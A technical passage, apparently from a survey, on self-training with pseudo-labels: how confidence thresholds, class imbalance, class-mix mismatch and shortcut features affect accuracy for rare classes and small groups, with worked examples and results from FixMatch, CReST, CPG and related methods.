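The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, so the gap between the classes grew from 22 points to 31. The measured expansion correctly indicated which class would improve, but this is one small task, and the teacher was a fixed rule rather than an earlier version of the student.

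### A linear classifier retrained many times

These theorems describe one round of training on a fixed set of pseudo-labels. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, followed a much simpler model through as many as 1,024 rounds. The data form two round Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. The classifier computes a logit from an input x,

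$$z=\frac{x\cdot w}{\sqrt{N}}+B$$

where N is the number of dimensions, and predicts one class if z is positive and the other if it is negative. The weights w set the direction of the boundary, and the bias term B shifts it towards one cloud or the other. (The name has nothing to do with unfairness.)

The model trains once on labelled data. In every later round, the current model labels a fresh batch of unlabelled points, and the next model trains only on those pseudo-labels. A penalty of strength λ keeps the weights small but does not apply to the bias term. Takahashi tuned the penalty and a confidence threshold to minimise the error after the last round, and found that the best settings depend on how many rounds are available.

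With few rounds, it's best to train on the most confident pseudo-labels, which are close to hard labels, and to change the model substantially in each round. This is how people usually describe self-training. The confidence threshold helps most when labelled data are scarce and the unlabelled batches are large.

With many rounds, soft labels and a very weak penalty work better, and each model differs only slightly from the last. Without any penalty, the new model would copy the old one. A weak penalty shrinks the weights a little in each round, but not equally in every direction. The points are most spread out along the line between the two clouds, so shrinking the weights along that line changes the predictions and raises the loss the most. Those weights therefore shrink more slowly than the useless ones, and the boundary gradually turns toward the correct orientation. Each round improves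 the direction by an amount proportional to the penalty strength λ, while the variance of the noise from each batch is proportional to λ². With a small λ, the improvements accumulate and the noise stays negligible.

For squared loss, there is an explicit formula for this. If M is the squared cosine of the angle between the weights and the ideal direction, then

$$M(t)=\frac{1}{1+(1/M_0-1)\,e^{-t/\tau}}$$

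where t is λ times the number of rounds and τ depends on the data. A classifier that starts at M = 0.25 reaches 0.48 after a time τ and 0.87 after 3τ. The formula requires more points in each batch than there are dimensions. Any start above zero eventually leads to 1, which is a weaker condition than in an earlier result on linear classifiers that Amini and colleagues describe, where the first classifier's error had to be below a fixed constant.

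When the two classes are equally common, a classifier self-trained for many rounds ends up almost as accurate as one trained on the same amount of data with true labels.

### Why imbalance spoils the result, and two fixes

When one class is rarer, self-training still does better than training on the labelled data alone but falls well short of training with true labels. The shrinking weights that improve the direction also cause this shortfall. The penalty doesn't act on the bias term, so B grows relative to the length of w, and the boundary drifts into the smaller class.

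Takahashi's error formula shows how unevenly the damage falls. Suppose the smaller class makes up 20% of the data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 in each direction, and the boundary already has the ideal direction and position. If the weights then shrink while B stays the same, the errors become:

| Length of the weight vector | Error on smaller class | Error on larger class | Average error |
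|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Half | 38% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| A quarter | 77% | 0.03% | 15.5% |

The larger class gains at every step. Halving the weights raises the average error by less than two points but nearly doubles the error on the smaller class. In practice, the tuned penalty is too weak to shrink the weights this far, but then training ends before the boundary has turned fully in the right direction.

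One fix is to anneal the pseudo-labels from soft to hard. Round t multiplies the old model's logit by 1 + at before converting it to a probability, where a is a small positive number. A logit of 1 gives a soft label of 0.73 at first and 0.88 once the multiplier reaches 2. The early soft labels let the direction improve, and the later, harder ones counteract the shrinking by pushing the logits away from zero. The other fix is to freeze the bias term at its value after training on the labelled data.

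With both fixes, the error nearly matched that of supervised training on true labels, even when the smaller class made up only 20% of the data. Without them, a gap remained after many rounds even when the smaller class made up 49.5%. The result with both fixes is close to a best case, however. Takahashi chose a by minimising the true error, which a practitioner can't measure without labels. Freezing the bias term also requires the first model to have set it roughly correctly, which is doubtful if the labelled set is very small or its class proportions differ from those of the unlabelled data.

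The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. It replaces an average over random datasets that is too hard to compute directly with an average involving n copies, or replicas, of the system. The method computes this second average for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then extrapolates the resulting formula to n = 0. Nobody has proved that the extrapolation is valid in general, so Takahashi calls the results predictions, not theorems. They are probably right for this model. Rigorous methods have confirmed many replica results for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a false minimum, and simulations in 8,192 dimensions agreed well with the formulas over 16 rounds. The analysis of many small updates needs further assumptions, including that each round adds some correct signal.

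### When the model doesn't fit the data

Two round clouds of data points are ideal for a linear classifier, but real data are messier. By the early 2000s, researchers were warning that unlabelled data can do harm when a model's assumptions are wrong. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error even where more labelled data would reduce it.

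A mixture model describes each class as a cloud of some assumed shape and fits the clouds to labelled and unlabelled examples together. If the assumed shape is wrong, the clouds that best describe the inputs may not best separate the classes, and a large unlabelled set shifts the fit towards describing the inputs. For instance, if bird photographs cluster more clearly by background than by species, the model may learn to classify by background, which fails for birds in unusual places. Cozman and colleagues attribute the harm to statistical bias, a systematic error that more unlabelled data won't necessarily remove.

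Expansion fails similarly in this example, because a waterbird on land may have many neighbours among landbirds on land and few among waterbirds on water.

### A small group that is mostly mislabelled

None of these theorems covers the case where the teacher mislabels most of a small group. The claims below are inferences from the same kind of counting.

Suppose there are 1,000 dogs, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and the teacher mislabels 90 of the dogs in group A and 70 of those in group B as cats. The teacher's overall error is 16%, below the one-third limit. If group B is an isolated, well-connected cluster, a consistent student must give all 100 of its dogs the same label. Labelling them all cats gives a lower loss, because it contradicts only 30 pseudo-labels, while labelling them all dogs contradicts 70.

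If the student also corrects every mistake in group A, its overall error falls from 16% to 10%. Group A's error falls from 10% to zero, but group B's rises from 70% to 100%, because the same consistency that corrects group A's labels removes the remaining correct labels in group B. The theorem from Wei and colleagues rules this out only through its expansion condition, which an isolated group B doesn't satisfy.

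Links between the groups can reverse the outcome. If some of group B's dogs are neighbours of group A's, treating the groups differently makes the student inconsistent on images along the border. Misclassifying group B's dogs avoids contradicting 40 pseudo-labels, but with the weights that Wei and colleagues use at c = 6, each inconsistent image counts about 1.7 times as much as a contradicted label. Labelling both groups correctly is therefore better for the student's training objective once 24 or more images lie along the border. Stronger image alterations or better pretrained features could create more links, provided they don't also bring group B's dogs closer to the cats.

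## Confidence thresholds and the examples they leave out

In the example of the mislabelled dogs, the student trained on every pseudo-label. Most practical methods use only high-confidence ones. This excludes many wrong labels, but it can also exclude one group's examples far more often than another's.

### The FixMatch rule

The standard selection rule comes from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. Their loss on the n unlabelled images in a batch is

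$$\ell_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(\max q_b\ge\tau\right)\,H\!\left(\hat q_b,\;p(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\right)$$

Here q_b holds the model's probabilities for the lightly altered copy of image u_b, q̂_b is the resulting hard label, and H is the cross-entropy between that label and the prediction for the heavily altered copy, 𝒜(u_b). The term 𝟙(…) is 1 if the highest probability reaches the confidence threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 on most of their datasets.

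Under this rule, a dog photograph that the model calls a cat with probability 0.6 adds nothing to the loss. It stays in the pool, and FixMatch checks it again whenever it comes up in a batch. If the model later assigns "cat" a probability of 0.96, the wrong label counts as much in the loss as a correct one.

FixMatch's formula divides by the total number of unlabelled images, including the rejected ones. If only a tenth pass the threshold, the pseudo-labels have a tenth of the weight they would have if all passed. Few predictions pass early in training and more pass later, so the pseudo-labels' weight grows automatically. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why FixMatch doesn't need the gradual increase in weight that Lee used.

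Sohn et al. (2020) varied FixMatch's confidence threshold using 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10. The error was lowest at 0.95 and not much higher at 0.97 or 0.99, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. They concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. But these results are averages over ten equally common classes, so they don't show which classes had examples left out.

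### Unequal coverage

Coverage is the share of a group's unlabelled examples that receive an accepted pseudo-label. In this invented example, the model is less confident and less accurate on the smaller group:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled examples | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Coverage | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Accepted labels | 7,200 | 300 | 7,500 |
| Correct accepted labels | 6,984 (97%) | 240 (80%) | 7,224 (96.3%) |
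| Wrong accepted labels | 216 | 60 | 276 |

Group B falls from 10% of the pool to 4% of the accepted labels, and a fifth of its labels are wrong. Neither problem is visible in the totals. If group B is a rare class, the lost examples can also reduce its recall, the share of its true members that the model finds. A fairness penalty that lowers the model's confidence would reduce coverage further.

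Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, found equally large differences in real data. They trained a classifier on 1% to 40% of 10,000 photographs of seven types of sky and pseudo-labelled the rest at a threshold of 0.95. Depending on the number of labelled images, 94.6% to 97.7% of the accepted labels were correct. Coverage varied much more, as four of the seven types show:

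| Type of sky | Coverage with 1% labelled | Coverage with 40% labelled | Correct among accepted labels naming this type, 1% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 71.5% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Cumulonimbus | 32.4% | 63.0% | 92.9% |
| Stratocumulus | 18.2% | 32.7% | 73.4% |
| Mixed clouds | 4.3% | 22.7% | 33.3% |

With 1% labelled, clear skies made up about 22% of the unlabelled pool but 44% of the accepted labels.

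Most of these labels were correct, but they hardly helped. Bou Dagher and colleagues compared each model with a control that started from the same parameters and trained for the same number of updates on the labelled images alone. The difference in test accuracy ranged from −0.65 to +0.12 percentage points. They attribute this to selection, because the model already classified most of the accepted images well.

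The gradient formula supports the same conclusion. The model's average confidence in the accepted labels was at least 98.4%, so the gradient on a typical correct label's logit is only about −0.016. FixMatch can get a larger gradient from a confident label because it applies the label to a heavily altered copy of the example, on which the model may be much less certain. This benchmark used no alterations, so its result may not apply to FixMatch. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy alterations with light ones, FixMatch's accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

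Bou Dagher and colleagues also tried the opposite, selecting the images the model was least certain about and revealing their true labels. With 10% of the images labelled, this raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, from 0.39 to 0.50 for mixed clouds. Pseudo-labelling raised it only to 0.40. Overall accuracy was about the same with either method.

### Why a higher threshold can widen the gap

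Raising the threshold to remove group B's wrong labels can make the group's accepted labels less accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that predict only when they are confident and otherwise abstain, for example by leaving an X-ray to a doctor. A self-training threshold selects examples in the same way, so their results are relevant to how accurate the accepted labels are, but the study did not cover what happens after a model trains on them.

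Across five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, average accuracy rose as standard models abstained more often. Worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA and both rose and fell on three other datasets. On the fifth, MultiNLI, the model judges how one sentence relates to another. Abstaining on half of all cases there raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the second-worst group's accuracy more, from 77% to 95%.

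Jones and colleagues explain this through the distribution of margins. With two classes, they define confidence as ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. The margin is the confidence if the prediction is correct and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At a confidence threshold t, the accuracy of the accepted predictions is

$$A(t)=\frac{P(\text{margin}\ge t)}{P(\text{margin}\ge t)+P(\text{margin}\le -t)}$$

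For symmetric distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean, the effect of raising the threshold provably depends on a group's accuracy without one. If that accuracy is at least 50%, it rises steadily as the threshold rises. If it is below 50%, it falls steadily.

The normal distribution meets this condition. Take three groups whose margins have a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of t = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88:

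| Mean margin | Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage at t = 1 | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

The classifier is more confident in its mistakes on the last group than in its correct predictions, so the threshold removes too many of the correct ones. The other two groups both improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 points to 27.

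Jones and colleagues also tested whether the worst group gets an even share of the benefit from abstaining. They compared the real thresholds with a baseline that kept the same total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but drew them at random, regardless of group. The worst group did substantially worse under the real thresholds. To do at least as well as under the baseline, it would need many more predictions with confidence near 50% than the other groups, so that abstaining removed its mistakes first. If its error rate is 20% and the others' is 5%, its margins must be at least four times as dense around zero (an even guess) as theirs. This condition is necessary when both the worst group and the others start above 50% accuracy.

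The problem mostly disappeared in models that were already about equally accurate for every group. In these models, abstaining improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets, but training them required group labels.

### Thresholds that adapt to each class

Other methods lower the threshold where the model is less sure. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) describes two of the best known. FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold, based on how well the model has learned that class so far. FreeMatch sets an overall threshold from the model's confidence and then adjusts it for each class.

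Suppose group B is a class, and a lower threshold doubles its coverage to 60% while the share of correct labels falls from 80% to 70%. Its correct labels rise from 240 to 420 and its wrong ones from 60 to 180, while its share of all accepted labels rises from 4% to 7.7%. Only 60% of the added labels are correct, so the gain depends on whether the model can learn from labels that noisy. If group B is instead a demographic group spread across all the classes, thresholds set per class don't target it.

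The method with the lowest error varies by dataset. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, with 100 labelled images from CIFAR-100, the error was 53.2% for FixMatch, 42.7% for FlexMatch and 38.1% for FreeMatch. With 100 labelled biomedical images from TissueMNIST, FixMatch had the lowest error, at 55.1%, compared with 57.8% for FlexMatch and 57.4% for FreeMatch, though differences of that size could be due to chance.

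Tarubinga tested adaptive thresholds with a much stronger teacher, built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. The task was segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The score for each class is the overlap between its predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, and the overall score is the average across classes. With 183 labelled images from the Pascal VOC dataset, a fixed threshold of 0.95 scored an average of 86.2 over three runs, while the averages for five adaptive rules ranged from 79.4 (FreeMatch) to 84.4.

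The evidence against adaptive rules is weaker than those averages suggest. Only two of the five differences were statistically significant, and in one run the fixed threshold scored below the best adaptive rule. The fixed-threshold models were also trained with a different loss on unlabelled images. Tarubinga estimates that the measurable differences in set-up explain about 1.2 points.

The explanation for the result is persuasive, though. The teacher gave 98% of pixels a confidence of at least 0.95, so lowering the threshold could add few correct labels. The fixed threshold of 0.95 let in 63% of the teacher's errors, and an adaptive rule with a threshold near 0.33 let in 99.9%. More than a third of the errors were therefore in the 2% of pixels below 0.95.

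Lower thresholds did not consistently help the difficult classes either. In a single-run comparison, the fixed threshold beat a class-adaptive rule on 18 of 21 classes. The adaptive rule lowered the threshold for television monitors, chairs and sofas. Compared with the fixed threshold, it scored 4.3 points higher on monitors but 17.8 points lower on chairs and 21.0 points lower on sofas.

On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, an adaptive rule scored 50.6 and the fixed threshold scored 49.1, again in a single run. The teacher was also very confident there, but only 89% of its labels with confidence above 0.95 were correct. Tarubinga therefore proposes checking the teacher on labelled images held out of training, and using the fixed threshold only if at least 95% of its confident labels are correct. Applied after the fact to six teachers, this check selected the better rule each time. Holding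 out the images is essential because the ADE20K teacher's confident labels appeared to be 98.4% correct on the training images, which is high enough to pass the check.

An overall accuracy check can still miss a group whose labels are less accurate. In the two-group example, 96.3% of all accepted labels are correct, so the teacher would pass even though only 80% of group B's accepted labels are correct.

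### Calibration and biased estimates of a gap

A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident for one group. A single confidence threshold then accepts that group's labels at a lower probability of being correct. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal the overconfidence.

Thresholding can distort a measured gap between groups even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, considers estimating how an outcome differs between two groups when membership is known only for a small sample and a classifier predicts it for everyone else. Suppose that half the people have a calibrated score of 0.7 for belonging to group B and half have 0.3, and that the outcome depends only on true membership. A threshold of 0.5 puts everyone in the first half in group B, but only 70% of them belong there,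 as do 30% of the second half. A true gap of 10 points then appears as a gap of 4.

Kurbucz derives the general formula. With hard labels, the estimate tends towards κ times the true gap, where

$$\kappa=\frac{E[a_{\text{hard}}\,a_{\text{soft}}]}{E[a_{\text{hard}}^2]}$$

One a term is the part of the hard label that the other variables in the analysis can't predict, and the other is the corresponding part of the probability. In the example, κ is 0.4. An analyst can compute κ from unlabelled data before estimating any gap.

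In a simulation with a true gap of 1, hard labels at a threshold of 0.5 gave an average estimate of 0.25, while using the probabilities directly gave 1.00. Discarding uncertain cases, as FixMatch does, could be even less accurate. At a threshold of 0.95, only 57 of 3,000 cases remained on average, and the mean squared error was 456 times as large as with the probabilities.

Soft labels are not always better, however. On a real income dataset with 2,000 labelled people, the mean squared error was 1.47 with soft labels, 0.05 with hard labels and 0.02 with the labelled people alone. Kurbucz studied a single round of labelling and did not measure classification accuracy, so these results concern how gaps are measured, not how they grow through retraining. A fairness audit using thresholded guesses of group membership could report a gap well below the real one.

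### Correcting the discarded examples

Changing the confidence threshold doesn't correct wrong pseudo-labels. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples* tries to correct some of the rejected labels and return those examples to training.

The study first measures how close each image is to a class boundary. It divides the image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other centre, so a ratio of 1 means the image is equally far from both. Halfway through a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100, the median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones. A threshold therefore removes most of the examples near the boundaries, where the classifier has most to learn.

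The method leaves the original selection rule in place and adds a small network that handles only the rejects. For each one, this network produces a corrected soft label and a score for how useful the example is likely to be. It learns through trial updates:

1. A temporary copy of the classifier takes one training step on the corrected labels.
2. The method measures that copy's loss on the labelled images and the confident pseudo-labelled ones.
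3. The small network adjusts its corrections to reduce that loss, and learns to give high scores to the corrections that helped.

The highest-scoring rejects then join the classifier's training with their corrected labels.

Adding this to five semi-supervised methods in six settings reduced the average error in all 30 combinations, by 1.49 percentage points overall. Many of the individual gains were smaller than the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains.

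The improvement depends on correcting the labels. With FreeMatch and 100 labels on CIFAR-100, the full method cut the error from 38.1% to 34.9%, but returning the selected examples with their original labels left it at 38.3%. With RegMixMatch, using the original labels raised the error from 39.6% to 44.5%. Correcting the labels also helped more than lowering the threshold. On a fixed set of images near the boundaries, reducing FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy from 33.3% to 34.2%, while correcting the labels raised it to 46.1%.

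These figures are averages over classes and don't measure the effect on each group. A group like B may also benefit less, because the trial updates are judged partly against confident pseudo-labels. If a fifth of those labels are wrong for group B, a correction that matches the wrong labels can look useful.

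## How common classes and majority-group shortcuts spread

The predictions that a confidence threshold selects from may already favour the majority, so self-training can add the classifier's errors to its training data. A classifier that is unsure between two classes tends to pick the more common one, so rare classes receive too few pseudo-labels. It may also rely on shortcut features that work for most examples but not all. A water background, for instance, may reliably indicate a waterbird in most photographs but mislead the classifier about the rest.

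### Majority preference before the first pseudo-label

Ordinary training on true labels already favours the majority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) divides the training loss into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, almost any step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority part. The model therefore tends to learn a "stereotypical" solution first, which fits the majority and ignores what is particular to the minority.

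They measured how long the minority takes to catch up. The figures below give the extra epochs before the minority's training accuracy reaches 90%, as a percentage of the epochs that the training set as a whole needed:

| Minority | Share of training data | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| High-income women in US census data | 3% | 416% |
| Bluish satellite images | about 3% | 45% |
| One CIFAR-10 class cut to 50 images, smallest network | 0.1% | 450% |
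| The same class, largest network | 0.1% | 145% |

If overall accuracy reached 90% after 20 epochs, accuracy on high-income women would reach 90% after about 103. The first two minorities are equally small, so size alone doesn't determine the delay. In a mid-sized network, accuracy on the class with 50 images stayed near zero for about 60 epochs.

In another experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained a network first on the majority alone and then on all the data. The second stage took 469 epochs on average but changed the parameters by only 0.6% of their overall size. A model that ignores the minority can therefore have nearly the same parameters as one that doesn't, and the total loss barely reflects the difference.

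A teacher that stops training once its overall accuracy looks good may therefore label the unlabelled data before it has learned the minority. Training for longer only partly solves this, because these accuracies were measured on training examples, and a network can memorise 50 images without learning to recognise new ones.

### Why rare classes lose pseudo-labels

Suppose a common class has 100 examples for every one in a rare class, and a certain kind of image is 20 times as frequent within the rare class as within the common one. For every 100 such images from the common class, 20 come from the rare class, so each has a one-in-six chance of being rare. The best single guess is "common", and hard pseudo-labelling assigns that label to all of them. The next model then trains on data in which the rare class looks even rarer than it is.

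Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this preference by giving the classifier a plain black image. The image contains nothing to recognise, so the output shows which classes the model favours by default. They used long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few, and the output closely followed the class proportions. This match disappeared when they removed the network's bias terms, the same kind of parameter that shifted the boundary in Takahashi's linear model.

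Rare classes lose correct labels more often than they gain wrong ones. Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, trained FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 whose class sizes range from 5,000 images down to 50, with a tenth of the images labelled. Recall was 98.5% and 99.7% on the two most common classes but 8.4% on the rarest. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, was 97.7% for the rarest class and 98.3% for the second rarest. It was relatively low for the common classes because the model assigned rare-class images to them.

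Those precision figures somewhat overstate precision on the unlabelled pool, because the test set has 1,000 images of every class. The model correctly identified about 84 test images of the rarest class and wrongly assigned about 2 others to it. The same error rates would give about 4 correct labels and 2 or 3 wrong ones in the unlabelled pool, which has 45 images of that class and about 11,000 others.

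Pseudo-labels can be skewed even when classes are equal in size. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to label the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. The dataset's 1,000 classes are about equally common, but CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one of them, three times the true number. FixMatch's pseudo-labels on balanced CIFAR-10 data were also skewed throughout training.

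Wang and colleagues attribute much of this skew to similarity between classes. The ImageNet classes that CLIP predicted least often usually had close lookalikes, and on CIFAR-10 FixMatch often labelled ships as planes. A model they trained with FixMatch, starting from CLIP's confident labels, reached 55.7% accuracy, below CLIP's 59.6%. Raising the confidence threshold could make the skew worse.

### Three ways to restore the rare classes

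Distribution alignment rescales predictions until their average matches the class proportions in the labelled data. It keeps a running average p̃ of the predictions on unlabelled examples and corrects each new prediction q using the labelled proportions p:

$$\tilde q_c=\frac{q_c\,p_c/\tilde p_c}{\sum_j q_j\,p_j/\tilde p_j}$$

Suppose a rare class makes up 10% of the labels but only 5% of the average prediction. If the model gives an image a 0.4 probability of belonging to that class, alignment doubles the 0.4 and slightly reduces the competing 0.6. After rescaling, the rare class has a probability of 0.58, so the image is given that label.

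Class-rebalanced selection leaves the predictions alone and changes which ones enter the training set. CReST, short for class-rebalancing self-training, works in generations:

1. Train a complete FixMatch model on the labelled and unlabelled data.
2. Predict a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Keep every image predicted to be in the rarest class and a smaller share for commoner classes, taking the most confident first.
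4. Add these images to the labelled set and train a new model.

With L classes ordered from commonest to rarest, and N_l labelled examples in class l, the share kept is

$$\mu_l=\left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

At α = 1/3 and a 100-to-1 imbalance, CReST keeps all predictions of the rarest class and about 22% of predictions of the most common class. An extended version, CReST+, adds distribution alignment, with target class proportions that become more even with each generation.

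Logit adjustment subtracts a multiple of ln π_c from the logit of each class c, where π_c is the class's share of the data. In the earlier example, full adjustment raises the rare class's probability from 1/6 to 20/21, or about 95%, which is correct if the two classes are equally common. A training variant adds ln π_c to the logits inside the loss, so that the network's own logits needn't account for class frequency.

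On balanced data, every π_c is the same, so the adjustment has no effect. Wang and colleagues' DebiasPL therefore replaces π_c with a running average of the model's predictions. It also requires a wider margin for classes the model rarely predicts. With four labels per class on balanced CIFAR-10, DebiasPL raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 94.6%. With CLIP's labels for ImageNet, it reached 68.3% accuracy, whereas plain FixMatch was less accurate than CLIP, its teacher.

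Wei and colleagues compared the other remedies on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 data, giving each the same number of training steps. Because the test set is balanced, accuracy here is the average recall over classes:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.3% |
| With distribution alignment | 69.7% |
| With logit adjustment after training | 70.4% |
| With CReST | 74.8% |
| With CReST+ | 78.1% |
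| With CReST+ and logit adjustment | 81.2% |

This gain comes with lower recall on some common classes. In one run, CReST+ raised recall on the rarest class from 7.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 98.7% to 93.8% on the most common class and from 83.5% to 76.9% on the fourth most common. Ordinary self-training, which kept every prediction, brought no improvement across generations. Too much rebalancing can also lower average accuracy. With α = 1, recall on the rarest class kept rising after the tenth generation, from 55.0% to 71.1%, but seven of the other nine classes got much worse and average accuracy fell by 3 points.

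### When the unlabelled data have a different class mix

CReST and distribution alignment take their target class mix from the labelled data, so they assume that the unlabelled data have the same mix. The two often differ. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) gives the example of street scenes with more pedestrians in one city than in another.

The class mix of the unlabelled pool determines which pseudo-label is more likely to be correct. The image that is 20 times as typical of the rare class as of the common one has a 17% probability of belonging to the rare class if the common class is 100 times as frequent in the pool, 95% if the two are equally frequent, and over 99.9% if the rare class is 100 times as frequent. Adjusting the logits as if the classes were equally frequent would label such images as the rare class, which would be wrong five times out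 of six when the common class dominates the pool and right almost every time when the rare class does.

The other two remedies, distribution alignment and CReST, can do harm when class proportions differ between the labelled set and the unlabelled pool. Suppose a class makes up 10% of the labels but half of the pool, and the model correctly assigns half of the pool to it. Distribution alignment scales the predictions back towards 10%, which cuts a correct 0.8 probability for that class to 0.31 and changes the label. CReST would keep every prediction of a class that is rare among the labels, even if that class dominates the pool. With two classes, a 100-to-1 imbalance in the labels and the reverse in the pool, CReST would select 464 examples of the class that is rare among the labels for each example of the other, even if every prediction were correct. If the labelled set is balanced, CReST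 keeps everything and becomes ordinary self-training.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It on a Leash*, tested several methods with a long-tailed labelled set and three kinds of unlabelled pool. The largest labelled class had 400 images, the largest unlabelled class had 4,600, and the imbalance was 100 to 1 in both sets:

| Method | Same mix as labels | Reversed mix | Arbitrary mix |
|---|---|---|---|
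| FixMatch | 68.4% | 57.6% | 62.2% |
| ACR | 73.2% | 62.5% | 60.6% |
| CPG | 76.9% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| True labels for all images, with logit adjustment | 85.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |

ACR estimates the pool's class mix, compares it with a few typical mixes and adjusts the logits accordingly. It beat FixMatch by about 5 points when the pool's class mix matched or reversed that of the labelled data, but had no advantage on the arbitrary mix. The comparison puts ACR at a disadvantage because Hou's team removed the typical mixes, which they considered advance knowledge of the pool. A related method, SimPro, estimates the mix by counting confident pseudo-labels. If many of those are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and SimPro then uses it to produce the next pseudo-labels.

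CPG, the method proposed in *Keep It on a Leash*, bases its logit adjustment on the class counts in its own training set, so it doesn't need to estimate the unlabelled pool's mix. Its main classifier trains on labelled images alone for 30 epochs. After that, CPG adds an unlabelled image to the labelled set only if the lightly and heavily altered copies receive the same class, both above the confidence threshold. It then counts the classes in the enlarged set, so the adjustment matches the data the classifier trains on, whatever the pool contains. However, the counts still include pseudo-labels, and the supporting theorem guarantees a large reduction in error only if the pseudo-labels' error rate stays under control.

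A milder mismatch does much less damage. Cheng and colleagues kept the classes in the same order of size, but the imbalance was 100 to 1 in the labelled data and 50 or 150 to 1 in the unlabelled data. CDMAD, which subtracts the logits for a blank image from those for each real image, still beat FixMatch by 12 to 13 points. Yet in tests by Hou's team, CDMAD did worse than FixMatch even when the labelled and unlabelled data had the same class mix. With both at 100 to 1, CDMAD's accuracy was 83.6% in one study and 64.6% in the other, so these methods are evidently sensitive to more than the class mix.

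The number of labels matters too. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Distribution Estimation* that CPG loses most of its advantage with four labels per class on CIFAR-10. When they replaced a balanced pool with an arbitrary one whose largest class was 150 times the size of its smallest, CPG's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 50.2%. The accuracy of FreeMatch, which assumes equally common classes, fell from 69.9% to 45.4%. Part of the drop comes from the data themselves, since a model trained on true labels with logit adjustment also fell from 90.5% to 83.2%.

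SAGE, the method Hou's team proposed, scored 77.0% and 61.2%. It relies less on predicted classes and more on which images resemble each other. It links similar images, follows the links for several steps and pulls the features of connected images together. Like Debiased Self-Training, it gives the pseudo-labels a separate head. SAGE makes no assumption about the class mix, but the team says it could fail if images from a very small class are connected mainly to images from a larger one.

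Many of these methods also require every class in the pool to appear among the labels, and *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) describes their performance as limited when the pool contains unknown classes.

### How self-training can remove a shortcut

Balanced class counts do not protect against shortcuts. If 950 of 1,000 waterbirds are photographed on water and 950 of 1,000 landbirds on land, a classifier that uses only the background predicts 1,000 of each. Distribution alignment then makes no correction, even though the classifier mislabels all 100 birds photographed against the less common background for their class.

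Self-training can nevertheless remove such a feature under certain conditions, as *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* proves. The theorem concerns a labelled set in which the shortcut predicts the label and an unlabelled set in which it is unrelated to the label. A linear classifier computes a score from the useful features x₁ and the shortcut features x₂, and its sign gives the class. Self-training minimises

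$$L(w)=E\left[\exp\left(-|w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2|\right)\right]$$

which, like entropy, is small when scores are far from zero. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weights to a fixed overall length.

Training on this loss reduces the shortcut's weight, even though the loss has no term for the shortcut, because the shortcut acts as random noise on the score in the unlabelled data. Suppose the useful features give a score of 3 and the shortcut adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. (The theorem uses Gaussian noise, but the effect is the same.) Without the shortcut, the loss is e⁻³, or 0.050. With it, the loss averages 0.077, because a score of 2 raises the loss more than a score of 4 lowers it.

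The result depends on both the starting classifier and the unlabelled data:

- The starting classifier must be fairly accurate on the unlabelled data, give the useful features substantial weight and rely only weakly on the shortcut.
- In the unlabelled data, the shortcut must be independent of both the label and the useful features. The useful features must form well-separated clusters that are neither too wide nor too narrow.

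The shortcut's weight then shrinks towards zero at a geometric rate. The general theorem doesn't establish the final classifier's accuracy. In a simpler case with one useful feature and Gaussian data, the classifier provably converges to the most accurate one possible.

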